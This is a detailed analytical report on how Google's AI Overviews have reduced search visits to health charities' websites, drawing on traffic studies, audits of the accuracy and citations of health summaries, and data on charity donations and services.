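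Individual months did not match perfectly. English visits had been gaining slightly on French ones before the launch, and if that trend would have continued without it, the true effect would be around 11% instead of 5%. But five months is a short period for projecting a trend.

The researchers also calculated how much unrelated drift the result could withstand. In the comparison with German, the fall remains statistically clear as long as the gap between the languages shifted each month by no more than 40% of its largest monthly shift before the launch. With French, the limit is 35%. They consider this tolerance considerable because such shifts could add up over eight months. But drift as large as that seen before May could account for the whole effect if it continued in one direction.

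The choice of comparison language changes the result more than any of these checks. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English with Japanese, they found a fall of 16.5%, three times the main result. That comparison ends in July 2024 because Japan received AI Overviews in August. Over those months, search visits to the English articles fell by about 15%, while visits to the Japanese ones rose slightly.

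School holidays may explain some of the difference. American schools close around June and Japanese ones not until late July, so American students could have stopped looking things up in English while Japanese students were still doing so in Japanese. The data begin in December 2023, so there is no earlier summer to show whether this happens every year. German and French holidays also start later than American ones, but the comparison with those languages continues to December, so a few weeks in June matter less.

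Chatbots are a smaller problem for this comparison than for the charities' own figures, because people in all three language groups could use ChatGPT. It would distort the result only if English readers had moved to it faster than German and French readers from May 2024 onwards.

### Why an earlier version found 15%

The paper first circulated in February 2026 with a much larger estimate of about 15%, which people still quote. The April 2026 version also includes that estimate, and its tables show where the figure came from.

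| | April 2026 version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | All page views | Visits from search engines |
| English articles | 52,262 popular ones | About 500,000 |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese | German and French |
| Period | October 2023 to August 2024 | December 2023 to December 2024 |
| Start of AI Overviews | 22 March 2024, when Google began US tests | May 2024 |
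| What it compares | Changes in the number of views | Percentage changes |
| Main result | −15% | −5.45% and −4.82% |

The last difference in method seems to matter most. Suppose an English article gets 1,000 views a day and its Hindi version gets 100, and both lose 10% in summer. The English article loses 100 views and the Hindi one loses 10. A comparison of the numbers of views would attribute the difference of 90 views to AI Overviews, a 9% fall for the English article, although both articles lost the same percentage of their views.

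Something similar happened with the real data. Average views of the English articles fell by 16.6%, and those of the other four languages combined fell by 13.5%, a figure calculated from the paper's averages. But the English articles initially had nearly ten times as many views, so subtracting the other languages' lost views from the English loss barely reduced it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also checked the result with two methods based on percentages, which gave falls of 3.5% and 8.1%. The October version's main results lie between those two. Most of the drop from 15% to 5% therefore seems to come from the switch to percentages rather than from evidence that AI Overviews had a weaker effect.

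The April version also divides articles by topic. Visits fell most for culture, by 19.6%, and least for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, by 7.4%. The researchers suggest that a short summary satisfies someone who looks up a celebrity but not someone who wants to understand a technical subject. If visits to articles on diseases follow the same pattern as visits to other scientific articles, that would be mildly good news for health charities. But these figures come from the same comparison of absolute numbers, so even the order of the topics is uncertain.

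### Why the fall is smaller than in the experiment

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If AI Overviews had affected only American readers, a 5% fall across all readers would mean a fall of about 13% among Americans. That would be close to the reduction of about 15% across all searches implied by the experiment's click rates.

But AI Overviews were rarer in 2024. Pew found them on 18% of Americans' searches in March 2025, compared with more than 40% in the experiment a year later. If they appeared on 18% of searches, the experiment's click rates would imply a fall of 6.6% among people who had the feature. If those people made up 40% of Wikipedia's readers, the overall fall would be only 2.6%.

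The affected share was larger than 40% for part of the study. Britain and India got AI Overviews in August 2024, and more than 100 countries and territories had them by the end of October. If the feature had reached 60% of English Wikipedia's readers on average, the predicted fall would be 4%. The clickstream includes people who used Bing and other search engines, which makes the predicted fall slightly smaller.

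So the fall at Wikipedia was, if anything, slightly larger than the experiment would predict. That is plausible, because people mostly go to Wikipedia for facts, and Google adds AI Overviews to factual questions much more often than to other searches. People also go to a charity's page on MGUS mostly for facts.

The 5% figure is a poor forecast for a British health charity in 2026, because most of its readers are in a country that has the feature and Google now shows it on far more searches, especially medical ones. The Wikipedia study is more useful as confirmation that the loss appears in real visits to a very large website, and not only among people who were paid to install a browser extension.

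### Google's objection

Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Referral counts do miss some search visits. A website recognises a search visit by the referrer, which is information the browser sends about the page the reader came from. *Google Explains How To Find Search Traffic In Analytics & Logs* (Southern, 2026) reported in November that, according to a Google help page, some visits from Search arrive without a referrer. Wikipedia would not count these visits as coming from search.

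Missing referrers would make every language's total too low, but would not by themselves create a difference between languages. They could produce a false 5% fall only if they became more common among readers of English articles than among readers of German and French ones, from about the time of the launch. This could happen if, for example, the links to Wikipedia in AI Overviews passed on no referrer. Google could settle this by publishing its own count of clicks to Wikipedia in each language.

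The October version measures referrals instead of page views, which makes it a more direct test, even though some visits are missing. Referrals count the visits an AI Overview can directly take away. Total page views also include people who follow links from one article to another or open Wikipedia from a bookmark, and changes in those habits can hide or exaggerate a loss from search.

### More comments on Reddit

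AI Overviews may have had the opposite effect on Reddit, a site built around conversation. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. Google's rules bar sexually explicit material from AI Overviews but not from ordinary results, so the researchers compared general communities, which AI Overviews can cite, with those marked "not safe for work", which they can't.

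After AI Overviews expanded beyond the United States in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to other communities, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The increase in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities about opinions, advice and personal experience as in those about facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that people can get a fact from the summary itself, whereas a summary of a conversation leads them to click through to read or join it.

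Reddit also gets more exposure than most sites. Among the ten sources that AI Overviews cite most, Reddit received 21% of the citations and Wikipedia 5.7%, according to an analysis by the company Profound cited in Search Engine Journal.

The result depends on the adult communities being a fair comparison. If new age checks or a change in Reddit's rules had reduced activity there, the general communities would seem to have gained by comparison. The starting date also complicates the result, because American users had already had AI Overviews for three months. The study counts comments, so it doesn't show how many people visited Reddit from Google or read without commenting.

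Views of Blood Cancer UK's forum rose by 86%, and Zhang and colleagues would expect this kind of community to gain. Someone who has read a summary of myeloma treatment may still want to know how another patient coped with it. But the rise is far larger than Reddit's 12%, and a small charity's forum probably appears in AI Overviews much less often than Reddit does.

The timing also fits poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra benefit to experience-based communities largely disappeared once Google introduced AI Mode. The effect on comments became slightly negative, and the effect on the number of commenters shrank by 59%. AI Mode reached Britain in July 2025, before most or all of the year in which the forum grew. The Reddit study makes it more believable that AI Overviews could send people to a patient forum, but it can't explain growth on that scale. The forum's records would show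 whether the growth came from Google, the charity's emails or existing members visiting more often.

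## When AI Overviews answer health questions, whom they cite and how accurate they are

AI Overviews can reduce a charity's visits only on searches where they appear. Researchers have found them on between 27% and 96% of health searches, and the figures vary mainly because the researchers searched for very different things. Whether the lost visits harm the people searching depends on what the summaries tell them. Audits have found some dangerous errors, but more often the summaries leave out something the reader needed to know.

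### How often health searches bring up an AI Overview

Mackereth and Foong looked at searches related to NHS content and found that about 70% of terms about conditions, such as their symptoms, causes and treatments, brought up an AI Overview. In the UK, only about 15% of searches about medicines brought one up, a far smaller share than in the United States. Searches for interactive tools, such as due date calculators, rarely produced one, because the summary can't do the personal calculation. On these figures, a charity's page on the symptoms of myeloma is much more likely to face competition from an AI Overview than its page on a myeloma drug. Mackereth and Foong don't say how many terms they tried.

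Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on a much smaller share of health searches, 26.6%, even though they searched from the United States, where the feature is older. Their sample had only 278 health searches, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. They also searched for trending topics, and health topics usually trend because of news, such as an outbreak or a famous person's illness, for which Google may not show an AI Overview.

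The wording of a search matters even more. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of others. The overall rate was 13.7% because questions made up just 7.6% of their sample. At the same two rates, it would have been 37% if half the searches had been questions and 59% if nine in ten had been. Among searches that weren't questions, the rate also rose with length, from 3.4% for two words to 38.7% for six or more.

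Studies that use health questions therefore find AI Overviews almost everywhere. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) used 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) used 3,611 health questions with a median length of 31 words, far longer than most searches. Two search companies have published broader figures. SE Ranking's figures are from Germany and appear in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026). Ahrefs' figures are from 146 million results pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*.

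| Source | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending health searches, US, March–April 2026 | 26.6% |
| Ahrefs, as reported by Search Engine Journal | Medical searches | 44.1% |
| Mackereth and Foong | Terms about conditions, UK | About 70% |
| Deda | Health searches, Germany | Over 82% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pregnancy and baby care questions, US, April 2025 | 84% |
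| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions, US, September 2026 | 96.4% |

The estimate of how many visits a charity has lost depends on the trigger rate chosen. With the click rates from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a trigger rate of 26.6% would reduce a website's clicks from Google by about 10%, and a rate of 84% would reduce them by about 32%. A charity could narrow this range by searching for the 50 phrases that bring it the most visitors and counting how many produce an AI Overview.

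According to the Patient Information Forum's report of a March 2025 meeting of charities, Google originally planned to exclude health searches from AI Overviews. The charities have asked why it changed its plan.

### Which websites the summaries cite

Xu and colleagues gave each website a credibility score between 0 and 1, based on ratings by experts and members of the public. For health searches, the sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.74, compared with 0.65 for those linked on the first page of results. About 27% of the first-page links for these searches went to social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 11% of the links in AI Overviews.

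AI Overviews cite better sites than the results page as a whole, but slightly worse ones than the links at the top, which people are most likely to read and click. Across all subjects, the top result scored 0.78 on average, while the sites in the AI Overview for the same search scored 0.74. The top three results also scored slightly higher than the AI Overview's sources.

The nearly 30% of cited domains that were missing from the first page don't explain this, since they scored a little higher than the other cited sites. But the scores were designed for news websites and cover only about 60% of the links in AI Overviews, so many small health charities probably have no score.

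Agnoli and colleagues studied only health and compared each AI Overview with the top five ordinary results. Just 44% of those results also appeared among the AI Overview's sources. The NHS website supplied 3.1% of the top results but 1.5% of the citations, and the American hospital group Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the top results but 4.7% of the citations. The commercial health sites WebMD and Healthline had larger shares of the citations than of the top results (2.0% against 1.4% for WebMD, and 1.8% against 1.3% for Healthline).

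The best-known sites make up a smaller share of the citations partly because the list is longer, with an average of 8.5 sources in each AI Overview that cites any. But the NHS also appeared fewer times in total, with 364 appearances among the citations compared with 442 among the top results. These were American searches, and Google may well cite the NHS more often for people in Britain.

The pages cited in AI Overviews also did slightly worse than the top results on four of six standard measures of quality for health websites. The largest gap was in whether a page came from a qualified author or a recognised institution. On average, 59% of the cited pages did, compared with 64% of the top results. This fits what Xu and colleagues found at the top of the page.

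In Germany, Deda counted 465,823 citations from 50,807 health searches. YouTube was the most cited website, with 4.4% of the total, although it came 11th in the ordinary results. Government and academic sources together supplied about 1%. Deda classed 34% of citations as coming from more reliable sources, including hospitals, health insurers and charities.

Not all of the other 66% is poor information, because Deda's less reliable group covers platforms not built for medical publishing, which would include a hospital's videos on YouTube. Of the 25 YouTube videos that AI Overviews cited most, 24 came from medical channels, but these videos made up less than 1% of the YouTube links. Google told The Guardian that it chooses high-quality content from reputable sources whatever the format, according to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. SE Ranking sells tools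 that track citations in AI answers, so it benefits if website owners believe that tracking ordinary rankings is no longer enough.

Charities can be prominent sources. In Deda's data, the ten most cited websites included those of the German Heart Foundation and a non-profit that promotes health literacy. None of these studies gives a figure for British charities. Hu and colleagues found that sites of low or medium credibility received nearly half of the citations in AI Overviews and featured snippets. However, they put non-profits in the medium group, alongside commercial health media, so a link to a pregnancy charity would have added to that share.

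### Comparing the summaries with their sources

An AI Overview may not match its sources, even when they are good. To test this, Xu and colleagues had a language model split each AI Overview into single claims. For example, "Myeloma often causes back pain and tiredness, and is more common in men" would become three claims. The model then compared 98,020 claims on all subjects with the full text of the pages that the AI Overviews cited, excluding social media and video sites.

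| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Most of these claims could still be true. If the cited pages describe the symptoms of myeloma but don't say who gets it, the claim about men counts as unsupported, although it is correct. Even a contradiction doesn't prove that Google was wrong. Some AI Overviews gave a correct forecast, but the weather site updated its page before the researchers read it.

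The pages that the researchers couldn't read also raise the figure. About 60% of the contradicted or missing claims were in AI Overviews that cited at least one social media or video page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%.

A wrong claim can also count as supported, for example when a website gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the AI Overview copies it.

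In another test, AI Overviews became more accurate while their links became less useful for checking the answers. For The New York Times, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 searches, using a standard set of short factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded its model, according to the newspaper's article as carried by the Miami Herald. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't back up rose from 37% to 56%, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports. Google said the study had "serious holes".

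Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 subjects in Xu and colleagues' study, at 94.8%. But Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements they could check in health answers (margin of error 45% to 69%). Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements.

Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the AI Overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages Google had attached to that statement. The questions in the later study were also longer and more complicated. Xu and colleagues had only 74 AI Overviews about health. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice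 contained it.

### Comparing the answers with what doctors expect

Agnoli and colleagues also tested the answers against medical opinion, using questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI created to test AI models. For each conversation, doctors had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

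The AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and errors for 11%, so out of every 100 accuracy points available, the answers lost roughly 41 through omissions and five through errors.

The completeness score is probably too harsh on Google, because the doctors wrote their lists for chatbots, which usually give longer answers. The AI Overviews averaged 283 words, too few to cover everything on a long list. Question length seems to matter less, since the combined score for accuracy and completeness was almost the same when the researchers used only the shorter questions.

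For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid. The AI Overviews made at least one of those claims in 22% of these cases, or about 460 answers, which is 13% of all those graded. They did much better in emergencies, telling people to get help with the right urgency in 95% of 413 cases and failing to do so in about 20.

Answers that depended on local circumstances, such as a country's own medical guidelines, did worst, earning only 19.5% of the points for accuracy and completeness combined. British charities write their pages around British guidelines and NHS services, so an AI answer can't easily replace a visit to their websites for these questions. But the researchers made all their searches with American settings, so the score doesn't show how well Google adapts its answers for people in Britain.

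Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements, so checking the links wouldn't have helped readers find the better answers. AI Overviews with no sources scored about as well as the others. One possible reason is that Gemini relies mostly on what it learned in training and adds links that roughly fit. If so, an answer's sources may leave out a charity's page that shaped it and include pages that didn't.

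Hu and colleagues used a simpler check in their peer-reviewed audit. They compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet for the 322 questions about pregnancy and baby care where Google showed both. The two answers disagreed in about a third of cases. Only 2% of the pairs flatly contradicted each other, such as by saying "safe" and "unsafe". More often they gave different numbers, for example for when something happens or how long it lasts. The audit doesn't show which answer was right, so it can't give an error rate for either.

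Only 11% of the AI Overviews in that audit advised people to see a health professional, although Google says it often adds such advice to health answers. The figure for featured snippets was 7%. Hu and colleagues accept that there is no agreement on which questions need this advice, and a question about when babies start to smile probably doesn't.

Google seems to filter out some bad answers. The researchers found 157 AI Overviews that Google had placed in the page's code but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Some of the hidden answers contained anti-vaccination material.

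### The Guardian's investigation

These audits give averages, while the best-known individual examples come from a Guardian investigation, which OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) dates to 2 January 2026. The newspaper ran a range of health searches and asked charities and medical experts to review the AI Overviews.

Search Engine Journal describes several objections from charities. An AI Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another Overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which Athena Lamnisos of the Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, said was wrong. Stephen Buckley of Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice"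 and could lead people to avoid seeking help.

The liver blood test example shows how an omission can be as harmful as a false statement. People who searched for the normal range saw numbers that were not adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns*. The British Liver Trust had noticed the problem in early 2025. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, said that many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage. Someone who wrongly concludes that a result is normal may therefore have no other warning, and may not go back to the doctor.

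Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that the summaries it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets and that the "vast majority" were factual and helpful. Later it told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that the information in many of them "was not inaccurate". That could be true of the liver answer if each range was correct for some group of patients, but a reader from another group could still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

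By 11 January, Google appeared to have removed the AI Overviews for some liver searches. DRWF, a diabetes charity, names two phrases, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Android Authority pointed out that Google had removed them only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general. Google doesn't comment on individual removals, but said it makes broad improvements when AI Overviews miss context. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust called the removal "excellent news", though she still had concerns.

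The investigation shows that serious errors happen, but not how often. The journalists were looking for problems, and Search Engine Journal doesn't report how many searches they ran or how many answers the experts found acceptable. Repeating a search could bring up a different summary, so a charity that finds an error may be unable to show it to Google the next day.

Charities also have a stake in the question, since they lose visits when people trust the summary. The Patient Information Forum, which worked with The Guardian on its reports, campaigns on AI and health information with Macmillan Cancer Support, Cancer Research UK and others. In its 2025 survey, nearly half of the members who responded had seen misinformation in AI Overviews (Patient Information Forum). This figure counts organisations that had noticed at least one error, and a charity that runs hundreds of searches will probably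 find one even if errors are rare. But these charities employ specialists who know their disease well, so their interest in web traffic is a poor reason to dismiss warnings such as Pancreatic Cancer UK's about dangerous dietary advice.

### When a lost visit matters

A fall in visits to a charity's website can't show whether people are worse informed, because the traffic figures look the same whether the AI Overview they read was complete or not. Someone who searches for "what is MGUS" and reads that it is usually harmless but needs regular blood tests may have learned what they wanted, and loses little by not visiting the charity's website. If the overview leaves out the blood tests, the reader may be just as satisfied and also not visit.

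In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews led to about 230 fewer clicks for every 1,000 searches that showed one. If 13% of the summaries contained a claim that doctors had warned against, and people were equally likely to leave after a good or bad summary, roughly 30 of those lost clicks would follow a summary with such a claim. The real number is probably lower, because HealthBench questions are harder than most searches. Omissions would affect many more people, but most omissions do less harm.

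People might protect themselves by reading further. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* describes interviews in which people searched for health information and explained their choices aloud. About a third commented on AI Overviews, and most of those who read them were sceptical. Five said they skipped them, one because of Google's early advice to eat rocks. Nobody reported stopping at the summary. But people may search more carefully when they know a researcher is watching than they do at home. In the experiment, many more searches ended without a click when Google showed an AI Overview.

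What people would have read instead also matters. Without the AI Overview, they might have visited Blood Cancer UK, or a commercial site with worse information than the summary. Agnoli and colleagues compared the sources of AI Overviews with the top search results, but used the doctors' lists to grade only the AI Overviews. Grading a charity's page on the same questions would show what a reader loses by stopping at the summary.

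## What fewer visits mean for donations, services and patients

Lee Batchelor of the Mental Health Foundation told McPhee that if someone finds trusted, evidence-based information that helps them, that is "still a positive outcome" and part of the charity's mission, even if the person never opens its website. His view doesn't cover people who read only an AI summary that is incomplete or wrong, as audits have found some to be.

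Marc Ruben, a partner at M+R, says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How leaning into AI search can help your org find donors* that many non-profits don't appear in AI searches, so they get fewer visitors whom they could turn into donors, advocates or volunteers. Chris Maddocks of Blue State, interviewed by Uchida (2025) in *How will AI tools affect online giving?*, expects fewer donations now and fewer newsletter sign-ups, which would leave charities with fewer people to ask for donations later. Both men's agencies sell help with online fundraising.

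Ruby Harrison-Stock of Save the Children suggested that some of the charity's traffic isn't lost, because people now find the charity through AI answers instead. PPC Land's *Blood Cancer UK loses 53% of leukaemia page views to Google AI* (2026) objects that nobody has shown that a mention in an AI answer wins supporters the way a visit does.

### Income while search traffic fell

Of the six charities, only The Brain Tumour Charity told McPhee what had happened to its donations. They held steady as its web traffic fell. Russ Peach said this was because donations come from campaigns rather than information pages.

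This tells us more about where people give than why. A woman who donates after an email appeal counts as a campaign donor, even if she joined the mailing list two years earlier through a page about her brother's type of tumour. The charity also gave no amounts or donor numbers, and income can stay steady while the number of donors falls if those who remain each give more.

In the United States, online income rose while search traffic fell. M+R's *Benchmarks Study* found that online revenue at the median non-profit grew by 15% in 2025, after two fairly flat years. Because this figure is a median, a few very successful organisations can't have produced the rise on their own. Online revenue grew by at least 14% at both small and large non-profits.

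M+R describes the rise as a response to a crisis. Two-thirds of the participants that received government funding got less of it in 2025 than in 2024, and donors gave more to help. Revenue rose most, by 37%, at public broadcasters and at hunger and poverty charities, after well-publicised federal cuts to public broadcasting and food assistance. British health charities had no comparable boost, so M+R's figures are a poor guide to their income.

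Crisis giving could have hidden a loss of income from search, though probably not a very large one. According to Uchida, unpaid search brought in nearly 30% of annual online revenue at the non-profits Blue State studied, where search visits later fell by 35%. Suppose a non-profit raised $100,000 online in 2024, including $30,000 through search. If its search income also fell by 35%, to $19,500, it would need $95,500 from other sources, 36% more than they brought in the year before, to reach M+R's average growth of 15%.

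A food bank might have managed that in 2025, but most of M+R's participants probably didn't. This comparison is rough because the two agencies studied different organisations, but it suggests that search income fell by less than search visits. Uchida also warned in a December 2025 article that the fall in visits could hurt year-end fundraising. M+R's participants received 37% of their online revenue for the year that month, and the annual total was still well above the previous year's.

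One reason may be that people who donate after a search often aren't looking for information. M+R describes them as highly motivated and often prompted by a news story or the charity's own marketing. Someone who sees an appeal on television and types the charity's name into Google counts as a visitor from unpaid search, but that search wouldn't bring up an AI Overview about symptoms. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews had no measurable effect on clicks from searches for a particular website.

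Maddocks also took comfort from this in 2025, when, according to Uchida, searches for a non-profit's name did not bring up AI Overviews. That protection looks weaker now that AI Overviews appear in most of the big-brand searches Ahrefs tracked.

### Fewer visits and more money at Mercy Corps

At Mercy Corps, an international aid organisation, visits from unpaid search fell by 37% in a year, but revenue from those visits rose. Forum One's *How One Nonprofit Turned AI's Traffic Disruption Into Strategic Advantage* quotes Paul Bock, the charity's director of digital development, who calls the remaining visits "good organic search traffic". In this account, people casually looking for information got it from AI answers, while committed supporters kept visiting the site.

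Losing casual visitors can raise the share of visitors who donate without raising the amount donated. Suppose 1,000 people used to arrive from search and ten of them donated. If 370 people who would never have donated stop coming, the donation rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, but there are still ten donors. Donation revenue rises only if more people give or the average gift grows.

Something other than AI Overviews therefore probably increased Mercy Corps' search income. One possible cause is the crisis giving that M+R describes. In its study, 78% of the disaster and international aid organisations that received government funding had their federal funding reduced. Better donation pages or a well-timed campaign could also have raised the income. Forum One doesn't say how much revenue rose, and it had a reason to publish an encouraging case because it worked with Mercy Corps on the charity's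 response to AI.

Mercy Corps' experience shows that search visits can fall sharply without reducing income from search in the same year. This fits Batchelor's impression that people who still come to the Mental Health Foundation's website have a clearer purpose, such as finding support or donating. But the same may not be true of a cancer charity, whose casual visitors may be patients who will care about the disease for the rest of their lives, rather than students who need facts about a famine, as an aid organisation's may be.

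Visits from chatbots don't yet make up for lost donations. Among the non-profits in Blue State's study, AI tools supplied 2% of visits, and those visitors donated at about one-eighth of the average rate, so they made about one in every 400 donations. Their average gift was $250, close to the $254 average for donors from search. Maddocks thinks people use AI to research causes before they are ready to give, and expects more of them to donate once they can do so inside the AI tools.

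### Why lost donors would show up late

PPC Land argues that the charities' losses will affect future donors more than this year's income, because many people first come into contact with a charity through search. M+R's data on returning donors give a rough idea of how slowly that would happen. Of the people who first gave online in 2024, 24% gave again in 2025, compared with 66% of 2024 donors who had also given in an earlier year.

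In the following example, a charity gains 1,000 new donors a year and keeps them at those rates. Half of the new donors first found the charity through an information page and made their first donation a year later. In year 1, visits to the information pages fall by 30% and do not recover. All figures except the two return rates are invented.

| | New donors | Returning donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
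| Before the fall | 1,000 | 706 | 1,706 |
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 706 | 1,706 |
| Year 2 | 850 | 706 | 1,556 |
| Year 3 | 850 | 670 | 1,520 |
| Year 5 | 850 | 630 | 1,480 |

In year 1, the charity would see a sharp fall in visits but not in donations. The number of donors would drop by 9% in year 2 and be 13% below its starting level by year 5, because having fewer new donors each year leads to fewer returning donors later.

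Income would fall even more slowly at first. New donors supplied 31% of online revenue in M+R's study, so 15% fewer of them would reduce revenue by just under 5% in year 2, if gift sizes stayed the same. A charity could easily miss a change of that size in a year when a news story or a large appeal changed its income by 15%.

The Brain Tumour Charity's steady donations would fit year 1 of this example. They would fit equally well if information pages produced hardly any donors, and then the fall in visits would never affect income much. The result depends almost entirely on the share of donors who start on an information page, which I set at half only to make the effect easy to see.

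A charity could estimate that share by checking its records for how many first-time donors had earlier signed up for a newsletter on one of those pages.

Other changes in giving will make the effect harder to recognise when it comes. The number of donors in Britain has been falling for almost a decade (Ballam, 2026, *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*), so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. In the United States, one-off gifts grew faster than monthly ones in 2025, reversing the usual pattern, and M+R notes that donors who give in an emergency are hard to keep. If many of them don't return, income could drop in 2026 or 2027 for reasons unrelated to search.

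### Which charities donors find

Total donations could also hold steady while money moves from some charities to others. In October 2026, Dunckelman and Pfeifer argued in *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap* that AI is narrowing the ways donors find non-profits worth supporting. They imagine a woman who reads about children dying from preventable causes and wants to help, but knows little about charities. A few years ago, she might have asked a search engine where to donate and got a long list of links. She could have spent an hour reading charity ratings and annual reports, and comparing local organisations with global ones.

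Dunckelman and Pfeifer accept that this was an imperfect way to choose. But it gave her a chance to come across organisations she had never heard of, which might not happen with an AI answer that recommends two or three charities. When Bennett Gigg searched for ways to donate to Gaza in 2024, the AI Overview suggested only UN Crisis Relief and Oxfam.

A 2024 experiment randomly assigned 291 American donors to choose a new charity for a $50 donation, using either a search platform run by the non-profit Giving Compass or ordinary internet tools. The two groups were almost equally likely to give and gave almost the same amounts, but to different kinds of organisation, according to Giving Compass' *The Search Algorithm Decides Which Nonprofits Survive*. The tool people use to find charities can therefore change which ones get money without changing how much people give, and a figure like M+R's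 15% would not show that shift.

The experiment did not test AI Overviews, though. The Giving Compass platform was also designed to widen people's choice, by prompting them to explore local organisations and look beyond familiar names. The result shows that such prompts can work, but it does not show that Google's summaries have the opposite effect.

AI Overviews might even widen the choice in some cases, since nearly 30% of the domains they cite don't appear on the first page of ordinary results. UK Fundraising's *How UK charities show up in AI search* reports that the agency Platypus Digital examined 15 of Britain's most prominent charities and concluded that a big brand doesn't guarantee visibility in AI search. A researcher could test Dunckelman and Pfeifer's claim by running the same donation searches many times and counting how many different charities appear in the AI answers and in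 the links below them.

So far, few donors say they use AI to find and research causes. In Blue State's survey of 1,728 donors, 4.5% did, or about 78 people. AI answers may reach more donors than that, because people who see an AI Overview during an ordinary search may not think of themselves as using AI.

### What Mind's 60% figure means

Mind's research covers people seeking support, not donors. *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (Mind, 2026) found that 60% of people who had used a chatbot to support their mental health in the past 12 months said they had used it instead of formal support, such as a GP, talking therapy or counselling. McPhee reported the figure more broadly, as 60% of people turning to chatbots for mental health support.

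Only one in five people had used a chatbot in this way, according to Patient Information Forum's *Mind publishes new resources on impact of AI on mental health*. Three-fifths of those users had done so in place of formal support, which is about one person in eight overall (12%).

Other polling gives a higher figure for overall chatbot use. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of British adults have used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, ranging from 64% of those aged 25 to 34 to 15% of those aged 55 and over. Mind asked only about the past year, which may explain part of the gap. The two charities also used different polling companies.

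Among people who had used a chatbot instead of formal support, 31% said they preferred it, 18% couldn't get formal support, and 11% said the available support didn't meet their needs. Those who couldn't get formal support were only about 2% of everyone surveyed, but they may be the people for whom a charity's helpline or local group matters most. Mind also found that 84% of respondents thought it important to be able to reach a human as well as an AI tool.

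These results provide little evidence about visits to Mind's website. The survey compared chatbots with doctors and therapists, not with a charity's information pages, and it did not cover AI Overviews. People who use ChatGPT regularly may still read Mind's page on anxiety.

Mind has also begun to see reports of harm. Its safeguarding team received no concerns about AI before 2026, but nearly 10% of the concerns it received between January and July involved AI. Mind gives no totals, so the number of cases could be small, and the rise may reflect staff asking about AI more often. In July, Mind set up a 12-month commission that will examine, among other things, how AI affects the way people seek help.

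### Whether people still reach charities' services

The best evidence on services would be the number of people who call a helpline or join a support group after reading an information page. None of the six charities gave McPhee this number. Blood Cancer UK's forum is the only service with published numbers, and its use grew while visits to the disease pages fell.

A fall in visits wouldn't necessarily bring a proportional fall in calls to a charity's nurses. Suppose one in 200 visitors to a disease page goes on to call a nurse. If the page loses 10,000 visits a year, the charity might expect 50 fewer calls. But the drop could be close to zero if the people who stop at the AI Overview only wanted a definition. It could be more than 50 if newly diagnosed patients, who are more likely than most visitors to need a nurse, are also more likely to stop there.

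Losing even 50 calls could matter a great deal to the people who would have made them. The charity might not notice, because demand for helplines also depends on other things, such as waiting times for treatment. Total calls could rise even while fewer people found the helpline through search.

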